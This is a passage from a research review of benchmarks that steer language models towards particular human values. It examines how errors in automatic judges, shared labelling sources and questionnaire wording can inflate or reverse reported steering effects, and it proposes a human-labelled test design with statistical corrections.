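Ten models were tested with this method on 500 prompts and 32 values from four theories. Each steering prompt asked for one of four levels: −2 (strongly rejects the value), −1, +1 or +2 (strongly values it). Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed the least, particularly when a prompt told them to reject benevolence or universalism. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 changed the most, in both directions. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the ranking is mainly useful for showing how much models can differ.

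Some values were also harder to steer than others. Hedonism rose when the prompt asked for more of it but hardly fell when asked for less. Security mostly moved downwards, because the models' ordinary replies already expressed it strongly. Conformity barely moved, and it also had the smallest gain in Abbo and Belpaeme's test, which used a different model and instrument. Models may be hard to steer towards conformity, but automatic judges may also be bad at recognising it, since language models often label it as security.

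The main results measure how far each score moved from the unsteered reply's score, which shows whether +2 has a larger effect than +1. A model can pass that test without reaching any particular level. Kim and colleagues define the four levels relative to each value, so +2 doesn't mean the same strength for tradition as for security. A second kind of prompt is closer to a test of control because it includes example texts from a set part of the scale, such as 7 to 10 for +2. These prompts produced less extreme changes than the plain instructions.

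Steering several values at once is harder than steering one. When a prompt asked for five values at levels +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 largely determined the result, and the negative targets mostly weakened values without reversing them. With universalism at +2 and benevolence at −2, benevolence tended to end up near neutral, which makes sense if the two are neighbours on the Schwartz circle. A tester who measured only universalism would have called the steering a success, even though benevolence missed its target.

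Kim and colleagues chose Gemma-3-27B as the judge because it had relatively little ranking bias. It was also one of the ten models tested, and among the four that appeared easiest to steer. It might rank its own replies more favourably, so a second judge would make that result more convincing.

In the human evaluation, 25 people gave about 2,000 ratings and completed about 1,500 ranking tasks. When they chose between two texts, they agreed with the database's order 85.3% of the time. When they placed texts in a ranking, their positions differed from the judge's by about 0.4 places on average.

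*VALUEFLOW* also tests steered models against people's survey answers, so the result doesn't depend on a judge of the steered text. Kim and colleagues estimated value profiles for 22 demographic groups from a small part of a survey, steered models with the profiles, and had them predict each group's most common answers. Accuracy rose modestly, from 51.2% with only the group's name to 55.7% with its profile for Phi-4, and from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3-32B.

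### Matching a reply to one person's values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh set a more complicated target, because they wanted advice to reflect a particular user's priorities. They selected 152 varied value profiles from those of 959 Americans who had completed the 57-item questionnaire, and wrote 1,501 scenarios with a language model. In each scenario, someone asks for advice about a situation in which two values conflict.

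A person's strongest value may have nothing to do with their question, so a language model first labels each value's relevance to the scenario as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies this number by the user's score for the value and picks the two highest results. Here is an invented example for someone who asks whether to leave a secure job and start a company:

| Value | User's score | Relevance | Product |
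|---|---|---|---|
| tradition | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| security: personal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| self-direction: action | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| achievement | −0.6 | 1 | −0.6 |

The prompt would tell the model to favour self-direction and security and give less weight to achievement. It would leave out tradition, this user's strongest value.

GPT-4o-mini then rated each reply from 1 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of the nineteen values. The alignment score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, using only the values relevant to the scenario. A separate judge, GPT-4o, scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well its reasoning supported its advice.

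| What the model received | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| The user's demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The selected values, with activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| The selected values, with further training | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Knowing someone's age, gender, ethnicity and politics hardly helped. Selecting the relevant values worked better than providing the full profile, but the comparison is slightly biased towards selection because the same labeller chooses the values for the prompt and decides which values count towards the score. The selected-values prompt therefore contains a hint about the scoring that the full profile doesn't.

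People who read the replies noticed a much smaller change than these correlations might suggest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 participants rate replies to the plain question and replies to the selected-values prompt, on the same scale from 1 to 6:

| Participants' average rating | Only the question | The selected values |
|---|---|---|
| Values the prompt targeted | 4.44 | 4.62 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 |
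| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 |

Scores for the targeted values rose by about 0.19 points and the others did not change, which is good evidence that the prompt changed the right values. But the increase is small, even smaller than the difference between relevant and irrelevant values in the ordinary replies. The participants' ratings correlated with GPT-4o-mini's at 0.48.

The participants did not rate the values in replies from the further-trained model, which had the highest alignment score. A different group of 52 people rated that model's reasoning at 3.88, above GPT-4o's 3.41. The training may therefore have damaged the model's reasoning less than the automatic judge's scores suggest.

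### Reading the model's activations

A probe estimates values from a model's internal activations instead of its words. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, used one to follow a model's values through conversations of ten turns. Their probe is linear:

s = Wh + b

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the model after it has processed the last piece of text, and *s* contains a score for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers learned the weights *W* and *b* from three collections of texts labelled with values, including ValueNet and the argument data from Touché. On these data, the probes for the three models they tested had F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.63.

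Each conversation was about a conflict between two values, either self-direction and security or universalism and power. A second language model played the user and pushed towards one of the two values, while the researchers steered the assistant towards the same value or the other one. At each turn, they standardised the two probe scores and subtracted one from the other.

When the user and the assistant favoured opposing values, the value that the model favoured by default scored higher in 39 of 48 cases. But this count depends on where the difference between the two scores is set to zero. Zero means that both values are equally far from their averages in the probe's training texts, and a reader may not see them as balanced at that point. Comparing a steered conversation with an unsteered one avoids the problem, because moving the zero point affects both equally.

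An average over the whole conversation can also hide a short-lived effect. In one test, a system prompt steered Qwen3-14B towards self-direction while the user pushed for security. The difference was 2.10 in the first reply, then between 0.1 and 0.4 in the rest. If it had been 0.25 in each of the other nine replies, the average would be about 0.44. Some of this fall was unrelated to steering. The conversations all started with a fixed message, and even without steering, Qwen's score fell by 0.87 between the first turn and the last.

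The effect of activation steering lasted longer in several cases, but sometimes only because the model was repeating itself. When Liscio and colleagues used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B towards security, a language model judge's coherence score for the replies fell from about 93 out of 100 to 28. A probe can still produce a steady score for such text, so the researchers needed the coherence score to notice the failure.

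Liscio and colleagues call the probe's performance moderate and say they did not validate it against human judgements. They trained it on separate texts but applied it to conversations, so its F1 may not show how well it works on conversations. They also used the same texts to build their steering vectors, so the probe can show changes that might not be obvious in the words. But without human labels for the conversations, nobody can tell which of those changes a reader would notice.

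### Choosing between prepared answers

Abootorabi and colleagues made steered models choose between two prepared answers, one that expresses a value and one that is neutral about it, so they did not need a judge. The Touché arguments supplied 96.6% of the examples and ValueBench supplied the rest. The effect of steering is measured as the change in how often the model picks the answer that expresses the value.

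This test shows whether a model picks an answer that favors tradition over a neutral one, but not whether it would pick tradition over self-direction.

Besides testing how steering towards one value affected its neighbours and opposites, Abootorabi and colleagues compared the steering vectors themselves with the Schwartz circle. With twenty values spaced evenly around it, the expected similarity between two vectors is

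cos(*k* × 18°)

where *k* is the number of steps between the values. This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

Vectors made by averaging the differences between activations partly followed the circle. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between actual and expected similarities was 0.46 for the simplest averaging method and 0.51 for the best. Methods that adjust a vector until the model gives the desired answers had correlations of at most 0.12. Both kinds of method changed the steered value about equally well, but the averaging methods had more predictable effects on the other values, which a test of the steered value alone would not have shown.

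Some of the match with the circle could come from the labels. Most Touché arguments are labeled with several values, so two vectors may be similar because they come from some of the same arguments. When the researchers prioritized examples with only one label, the correlations fell, but the difference between the two kinds of method remained. The measurements of individual values are also fairly rough. The researchers tested each value on 20 examples (10% of 200), so one changed answer moves its accuracy by five percentage points.

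*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses choices to test a different kind of model, the reward model, which scores possible replies. Developers use those scores to train other models, so a reward model that can't adapt to a user's values would be a poor guide for training a personalised assistant. The benchmark gives the reward model a description of a user and two replies, and the model has to pick the reply that the user would prefer.

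The researchers combined 18 value profiles from the World Values Survey with 16 combinations of style preferences, such as warm or cold and verbose or concise. With 24 conversations and 24 comparisons for each, this gives 165,888 choices. They tested two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges.

Without a profile, accuracy was as low as 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With the full profile, which includes roughly 200 statements about values, the best model reached about 75%. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. This agrees with what Poole and Jahanbakhsh found about full profiles. Models seem to have trouble working out which parts of a profile matter for a question.

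The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had made no mistakes when given the relevant statements. This is a reasonable way to remove unclear examples, but it also excludes cases in which the value is hard to recognise.

The researchers then made values and style conflict. One reply expressed the user's values in a style the user disliked, and the other used the user's preferred style but matched their values less well. When not told which mattered more, all six models chose the reply with the preferred style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The profiles had more statements about values than about style, but this doesn't fully explain the bias, which remained when there were four of each.

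People checked the replies for ten of the survey questions and judged 98.6% of them valid, with 95.5% agreement. This shows that the replies mostly had the intended values and styles. The researchers derived the correct answers from the profiles, so the check doesn't show whether a real person with one of these profiles would choose the same replies.

### What each test scores

| Instrument | Study | Unit scored | Human check |
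|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait Values Questionnaire and ValueBench | *Human Values Matter* | An agent's answers | Earlier research with people supports the questionnaire |
| World Values Survey | *Do LLMs Have Values?* | A distribution of survey answers | About 95,000 respondents for comparison |
| Trained classifier | Abbo and Belpaeme | A reply with the previous turn | Human labels for ValueNet; none reported for the replies |
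| Automatic judge that compares | Han and colleagues | A steered and an unsteered reply | Three annotators, 300 items; 91.5% agreement with the judge |
| Automatic judge that ranks | Kim and colleagues | A reply among five anchors | 25 people; 85.3% agreement on pairs of texts |
| Automatic judge that rates | Poole and Jahanbakhsh | A reply, on nineteen values | 51 people; correlation of 0.48 with the judge |
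| Probe | Liscio and colleagues | Activations after each reply | None for the conversations |
| Choice between a value and a neutral answer | Abootorabi and colleagues | The model's choice | Human value labels for the Touché arguments |
| Choice on behalf of a user | Ghate and colleagues | The model's choice | People checked replies for ten survey questions; 98.6% valid |

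## What does coding error do to a reported steering effect?

A steering test compares a model's outputs before and after steering, so an automatic judge's errors can distort the result in the same ways that a classifier's errors distort a comparison between manifestos and news. Steering adds a further problem because it may change how easily the judge recognises a value, as well as how often the value is present.

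### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A tester wants a model to appeal to tradition more often. The judge has a true positive rate of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the same rates as the detector in the earlier scoring example. Before steering, 10% of outputs express tradition, and the judge flags 9.5%.

The tester tries two steering methods. Method A makes the model recommend, in ordinary words, what families and towns have long done. Method B makes it name the value, with phrases such as "honouring our traditions". These words help the judge find real appeals to tradition, so its true positive rate on method B's outputs is 0.80. But they also appear in outputs that don't give tradition as a reason for anything, so the false positive rate rises to 0.15. In the last row of the table, the outputs contain the same overt words but appeal to tradition no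 more often than before.

| Outputs | True share | Correct labels | False labels | Judge's count | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 9.5% | | |
| Method A | 40% | 20.0% | 3.0% | 23.0% | +30 | +13.5 |
| Method B | 30% | 24.0% | 10.5% | 34.5% | +20 | +25 |
| Overt words only | 10% | 8.0% | 13.5% | 21.5% | 0 | +12 |

Method A's effect shrinks by more than half, which is ordinary attenuation. Method B's effect grows, so the tester would conclude that B works better, even though A actually added more appeals to tradition. The overt words alone produce a 12-point rise, nearly as large as the judge's figure for method A.

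If a value's true share π stays the same but the judge's error rates change, the false effect is

π × (change in true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (change in false positive rate)

which here is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.10, or 12 points. Nine of the 12 come from false labels, because most outputs don't express the value. For a rare value, a small rise in the false positive rate therefore matters more than a large rise in the true positive rate.

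Checking the judge on the baseline wouldn't reveal any of this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the one true share at which a judge's raw count is right:

FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

For the judge in the example, that is about 9% with ordinary wording, so the baseline count looks excellent. With overt wording it is about 43%.

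### Does steering make values more overt?

No published study seems to measure a value judge's error rates separately on steered and unsteered outputs, or to test whether adding value words alone raises the count. The size of the effect in the example is therefore a guess. But there is evidence that steering can change wording in this way, and some weaker evidence about how judges respond.

The best evidence on wording comes from Han and colleagues, who steered Qwen2.5-7B towards achievement. With vectors built from ordinary replies, the model often used the words "work", "project" and "high", while with vectors built from value prompts it used "achievement", "growth" and "goals". Han and colleagues also removed from each vector the part it shared with the other. The remainder of the prompt vectors made the replies much more repetitive, with 20% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with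 34% for the full prompt vectors and 36% for the vectors from ordinary replies.

The two kinds of vector are a little like methods B and A. The prompt vectors also scored slightly higher in the tests of value expression. They may really be stronger, but a judge that gives overt wording higher scores could produce the same ranking. Han and colleagues instructed their judge to ignore keywords in the dilemma test, but it may not have done so.

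Prompts that name the value may have a larger effect, since models tend to repeat the words they receive. *Reach Into The CHOIR* (2026) compared two prompts that asked models to describe themselves. Answers echoed the prompt's vocabulary at a rate of 78.3% when the prompt supplied cue words and 4.4% when it did not. The prompts did not ask about values, and they differed in more than the cue words. Still, Abbo and Belpaeme named the target value in their steering prompt but not in their ordinary one, and that difference could produce an echo.

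Activation steering can change surface style too. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that formal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the easiest traits to steer in both models tested. Rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest, so not every feature of style is easy to steer.

Unsteered replies may also be unusually hard to code. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with Claude, reports that the assistant's most common values are professional ones, which it shows in how it helps rather than stating outright. A judge may miss many of these. If steering makes the model state its values, the judge's count could rise even though the values behind its advice haven't changed.

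In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), two language-model judges labelled the morals of stories with Schwartz's values. The morals they agreed on tended to state the value explicitly, and they often disagreed about abstract ones. This is consistent with a higher true positive rate for overt texts, but agreement between two models doesn't show that either was right. The comparison also rests on a small set of examples.

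Research on abusive language offers an analogy for both error rates. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) found that classifiers that relied on keywords did worse on implicit abuse and on harmless uses of the same keywords. Today's judges are newer than those classifiers, but they also respond to superficial cues. Marioriyad and Rohban (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached invented labels to answers and found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old, and answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve such biases and found that even strong judges had several of them. Neither study tested value words, so they show only that a generally capable judge can still make this kind of error.

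### Is a rise in a neighbouring value a side effect?

A model steered towards universalism may also start to express more benevolence. This side effect is plausible because the two values are neighbours on the Schwartz circle. However, a judge that confused the two would also report an increase in benevolence, even if there was none.

Chetvergov and colleagues found that 29.5% of universalism texts were mistaken for benevolence, but only 2.9% of benevolence texts were mistaken for universalism. Suppose steering raises the share of replies that mainly express universalism by 30 points and leaves benevolence unchanged. With a judge that makes errors at these rates, measured benevolence would rise by about 9 points. If steering instead raised benevolence alone by 30 points, measured universalism would rise by about 1 point. A tester might then try to explain why steering toward universalism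 also raises benevolence but not the reverse, when the asymmetry comes entirely from the judge's errors.

Bad reference labels don't seem to explain these confusions. All eight confusions that recurred across models remained when Chetvergov and colleagues kept only the 611 texts for which both human annotators had chosen the reference value. Confusions between opposite values made up 6.4% of the models' errors, less than the 10.8% their general labelling habits would predict. The judge's mistakes thus follow the circle, so a test of whether steering follows the circle could succeed partly because of them.

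A fall in the opposite values is better evidence of a real side effect, as long as the judge can give a reply several labels. If it can give only one, more labels for one value mean fewer for others, including some of its opposites.

The same ambiguity can arise without a judge. Abootorabi and colleagues report that steering with the better methods raised compatible values and lowered opposing ones, which they interpret as correct transfer. But their prepared answers are based on Touché arguments, most of which have several value labels. If an answer in the test for benevolence: caring also appeals to universalism: concern, a model steered towards universalism: concern may pick it for that reason, and the test will record a gain in benevolence: caring.

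In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) steered GPT-4o with prompts and had it rate how similar various replies were to its own thoughts. Steering towards benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 points but security by 1.08. The paper concludes that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. But most of the models tested already ranked benevolence among their highest values, so it may have had little room to rise. Some replies may also measure both values, in which case the result reflects the benchmark as much as GPT-4o.

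Human annotators can distinguish side effects from confusion between values if they code the neighbouring values as well as the target. If they find benevolence no more often in steered replies than in unsteered ones, the reported rise in benevolence came from mistaking the target value for it.

### Values that the judge rarely finds

If a judge never detects humility, every method of steering a model towards it will appear to fail. The winning system in the 2024 shared task had an F1 of zero on humility, so it would have had this problem as a judge.

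A slightly better judge can be just as misleading. Suppose a judge detects 15% of appeals to humility and wrongly flags 1% of other outputs. If steering raises the true share of such appeals from 1% to 11%, the share the judge flags rises from 1.1% to 2.5%. With 500 outputs in each condition, the 95% margin for that difference is about 1.7 points either way, so the measured rise would not be statistically significant even though the real rise is 10 points.

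Conformity, which moved least in two of the earlier benchmarks, may be a case of this. A person could check by reading 50 replies steered towards conformity. If most clearly appeal to conformity, the problem is the judge.

An average over all values hides differences in how well the judge detects each one. A method that steers ten values equally well will seem to have an uneven effect if the judge detects some of them more easily than others, and its average effect will depend partly on how many hard-to-detect values are on the list. If a report gives the judge's error rates for each value, readers can tell whether steering had no effect on a value or the judge missed the effect.

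### When the steering data and the judge share a source

Suppose annotators of a training corpus gave the universalism label to most arguments containing the word "rights", including some only about parking rights. A steering vector built from these labels would partly push the model towards talking about rights. A judge trained on the same labels would count such talk as universalism. The steering would then appear to succeed even if the model had learned only to use the word.

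Liscio and colleagues used the same corpus for their steering vectors and their probe, but they removed one form of circularity. Adding a vector to the activations could raise the probe's score directly, whatever the model wrote, so they fed each finished reply back through the model without the vector and scored those activations. Any effect on the score therefore had to come from the text. But the text could still contain patterns that the vectors and the probe had both derived from the labels.

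Han and colleagues' study of steering vectors also used the same model to label the data for its vectors and to judge their effect. GPT-4o-mini sorted the target model's replies into those that expressed a value and those that did not, and the researchers built their vectors from the difference. GPT-4o-mini then compared steered replies with unsteered ones. Since the vectors point towards whatever GPT-4o-mini labels as value expression, it is not surprising that it found more value expression in the steered replies. There is good evidence that the effect is partly real, because three other judges showed similar overall trends and steering also changed behaviour in text-based games.

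Kim and colleagues score steered replies on a scale they built with value data from ValueNet and the Touché arguments, then check the scores against ValueNet. So high agreement with ValueNet is weaker evidence than agreement with people who had no part in ValueNet, such as the participants in their human evaluation.

Keeping the training and test texts separate stops a judge from recognising texts it has seen, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the labels in both sets reflect the same annotators' habits. Choosing a judge from another developer doesn't guarantee different mistakes either, since Chetvergov and colleagues found that errors were about as similar between model families as within them. The safest check is a fresh set of human labels from annotators who did not label the steering data.

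### Whose reading counts as success?

Suppose no reader sees tradition in a model's replies before steering, and two readers in five see it in every reply afterwards. If the tester uses a majority vote, the share of replies coded as expressing tradition stays at 0%. If the tester averages over readers, it rises to 40%, and if one reader is enough to code a reply as expressing tradition, it rises to 100%.

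Each of these answers can be right, depending on the purpose. It may matter whether most readers of a public information service notice an appeal to tradition, whereas for a personal assistant it matters whether the user notices it. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a fixed protocol has resolved their disagreements, and they treat the outcome as the truth. A tester who uses their method has to choose that protocol, preferably before seeing which choice makes the steering look best.

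*Value Portrait* questions whether readers' perceptions are the right standard. For each of 520 replies to real questions, an average of 46 people rated how similar it was to their own thoughts. A reply counts as a measure of tradition if people who value tradition identify with it more than others do. By a similar standard, only 5% of a sample of ValueNet items matched their original labels. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to write replies that each targeted a particular value, only 11.25% matched it.

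Those 89% of replies may still have expressed the value. A reply that recommends visiting one's grandmother clearly appeals to tradition, but if nearly everyone identifies with it, their answers won't correlate with how much they value tradition. The measure is also noisy. With 46 people, a correlation of 0.3 or more in either direction occurs by chance about 4% of the time. The researchers tested ten values for each of the 520 replies, so chance alone could produce roughly 220 of the 549 such correlations they found.

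*Value Portrait* is still useful for testing a different claim, that a model sounds like someone who holds a value. A tester needs readers' labels instead to claim only that the text appeals to the value.

### Do relative comparisons cancel the errors?

If an uncorrected judge's error rates are the same for every method, it may shrink their measured effects, but it will still rank them correctly on average. This partly supports the defence that a constant error should disappear when a tester compares two conditions. In the example, the judge would have counted 18.5% for method B at its ordinary error rates, below the 23% for method A.

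The defence fails when the error rates differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents a real case, in which two judges decided whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology questions correctly. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but both judges were much worse at assessing its answers than Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
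|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered, with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw labels reversed the result, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Correcting both models with shared error rates made the error larger. Using each model's own error rates gave intervals about 100 points wide. Only the prediction-powered estimates had the right sign, and they were too high. It is also much clearer whether an exam answer is correct than whether a reply appeals to tradition.

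Sharing error rates would cause the same problem in the steering example. If the tester measured them on the baseline and applied Forman's correction to every set of outputs, the corrected figure would be exactly 40% for method A, but 66% instead of 30% for method B. For the outputs with only overt words, it would be 37% instead of 10%, which would increase the false effect from 12 points to 27.

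Lee and colleagues recommend this correction partly because it remains valid when the proportion of correct responses differs between the human-labelled sample and the test. That holds if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct. A change in wording breaks this condition, so Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates for each model before deciding to use the same rates across models.

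Showing the judge both replies at once doesn't avoid the problem either. If the judge tends to pick the more overt reply when both appeal to the value equally, the method that produces more overt replies wins most of the comparisons.

### Are large effects safe?

A large measured effect is good evidence of the true effect's direction. Abbo and Belpaeme's classifier found the target value in 55% of replies to the ordinary prompt and 82% of replies to the steering prompt. If the steering prompt had changed only the wording of replies, the classifier's error rates would have had to change a great deal to produce this gap. For example, if half of the replies truly expressed the value under both prompts, and the true positive rate rose from 0.75 to 0.95, the false positive rate would still have to rise from 0.35 to 0.69. That seems unlikely, so the prompt probably increased value expression.

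The size of a steering effect is much less certain than its existence, and benchmarks often make claims about size. In the example, 12 points of method B's measured 25-point gain come from the overt words and 13 from the real change. The ranking is wrong even though the gain is large. A large gain doesn't show that one method beats another, because both methods may have large effects.

The size of a reported effect is even less helpful for a value-control benchmark. If the target was a rise of 25 points, method B would seem to hit it exactly and method A would seem to fall far short, when in fact both missed it by 5 points, in opposite directions.

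### Do questionnaires avoid coding?

A questionnaire with fixed answer options avoids coding error because nobody has to interpret the model's prose, but the wording of its items can cause a related problem. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) searched the Portrait Values Questionnaire for words from a value dictionary. For six of the ten values, including power and conformity, all the dictionary words in the items belonged to the value those items were meant to measure. A model steered towards the vocabulary of power might agree more with the power items simply because they contain similar words.

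*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) states a broader objection in its title. Such questionnaires are also likely to be in models' training data, as *Value Portrait* points out, so a model may reproduce familiar answers. If a tester uses open questions to avoid these problems, someone again has to code the answers.

A questionnaire is a reasonable way to test a claim about questionnaire answers, but to test a claim about the advice users will read, the tester has to examine that advice.

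### A test that could catch these errors

The failures above suggest the following design:

1. Write down the codebook, the target value and the rule for combining readers' labels before generating any outputs.
2. Give the same user questions to the unsteered model and to each steered version.
3. Add a control with value words but no new appeals. A baseline reply about booking a venue might gain the sentence "The hall is on Tradition Street."
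4. Draw a random sample from every condition, mix the outputs, and have at least two people label them without seeing the condition or the judge's answers. They should code neighbouring values too.
5. Report how well the annotators agreed in each condition.
6. Use a judge that had no part in producing the steering data, and report its error rates for every value and condition.
7. Correct each condition's count with that condition's own labels.

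The control works best if its sentences use stray value words the way actual steered outputs do. "Tradition Street" may be too easy for a good judge to dismiss, while "a choice that honours tradition" may count as a real appeal, so annotators should confirm that the control adds no appeals. In the example, the control would show that 12 points of method B's gain came from wording.

It would also test the annotators. People may also overlook subtle appeals, and correcting a judge with their labels can't recover the appeals they missed. If the annotators find tradition in the control more often than in the baseline, they too are reacting to the words, and even the corrected results will favour overt methods.

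Prediction-powered inference then subtracts the judge's average error in each condition. If the labelled samples represented their conditions perfectly, the example would come out like this:

| Outputs | Judge's count | Judge's average error | Corrected share | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.5% | −0.5 points | 10% | |
| Method A | 23.0% | −17.0 points | 40% | +30 |
| Method B | 34.5% | +4.5 points | 30% | +20 |
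| Overt words only | 21.5% | +11.5 points | 10% | 0 |

Method A is now ahead of method B, and the false effect has disappeared.

### How many outputs do people have to label?

Real samples are never perfect, so the corrected changes have a margin of error. For a 95% margin of 5 points either way on the difference between two conditions, the number of labelled outputs in each is

n = (v₁ + v₂) × (1.96 / 0.05)²

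where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of one label in the two conditions. With human labels alone, the variance is π(1 − π). A judge reduces it to π(1 − π)(1 − r²), where *r* is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's, if there are many more judged outputs than labelled ones and the estimate gives the judge the best weight. In the example, r² is 0.21 for the baseline, 0.27 for method A and 0.39 for method B.

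| Comparison | Labels per condition, people alone | Labels per condition, people and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Method A with baseline | 510 | 380 |
| Method B with baseline | 470 | 310 |
| Method A with method B | 700 | 470 |

These figures are rounded up to the next ten. A tester who wants the 5-point margin for all three comparisons, and for the control against the baseline, can label fewer outputs where the value is rare. About 470 outputs for each method, 260 for the baseline and 190 for the control would be enough, or roughly 1,400 in total. Without the judge, the total would be about 1,900.

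Two people labelling each output would need about 125 hours in total at the pace of the crowdworkers who labelled the 2022 arguments. That is a lot of time for a small research team, but it would cover every value on the list. Using the same user questions in each condition may also reduce the number of labels needed, because replies to the same question are often similar. Fiedler advises keeping these replies paired when calculating the margin.

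Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but planning a steering test around that number would be a mistake. The judge in their example has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, and it accepts 30% of responses, the same share it would accept if none were correct. The corrected estimate is therefore zero, and the interval is narrower because the method cuts off the part below zero.

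The number of human labels needed also depends on the correction. To estimate method A's share alone to within 5 points, a tester would need about 370 labels without a judge, or about 270 with the prediction-powered correction. With a judge this weak, Forman's correction would need about 980, more than using no judge, even if the error rates were measured on method A's own outputs, because dividing by 0.45 enlarges the sampling errors.

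The sample sizes above are for estimating the corrected shares, and they give much less precise estimates of the judge's error rates. Of 260 baseline outputs, only about 26 would express tradition, so an estimated true positive rate of 0.50 would have a margin of error of about ±19 percentage points. A tester could easily miss a rise in that rate to 0.80 for method B. The prediction-powered correction doesn't require a separate estimate of the rate, but a tester who wants to know why the counts were wrong must label more outputs that express the value.
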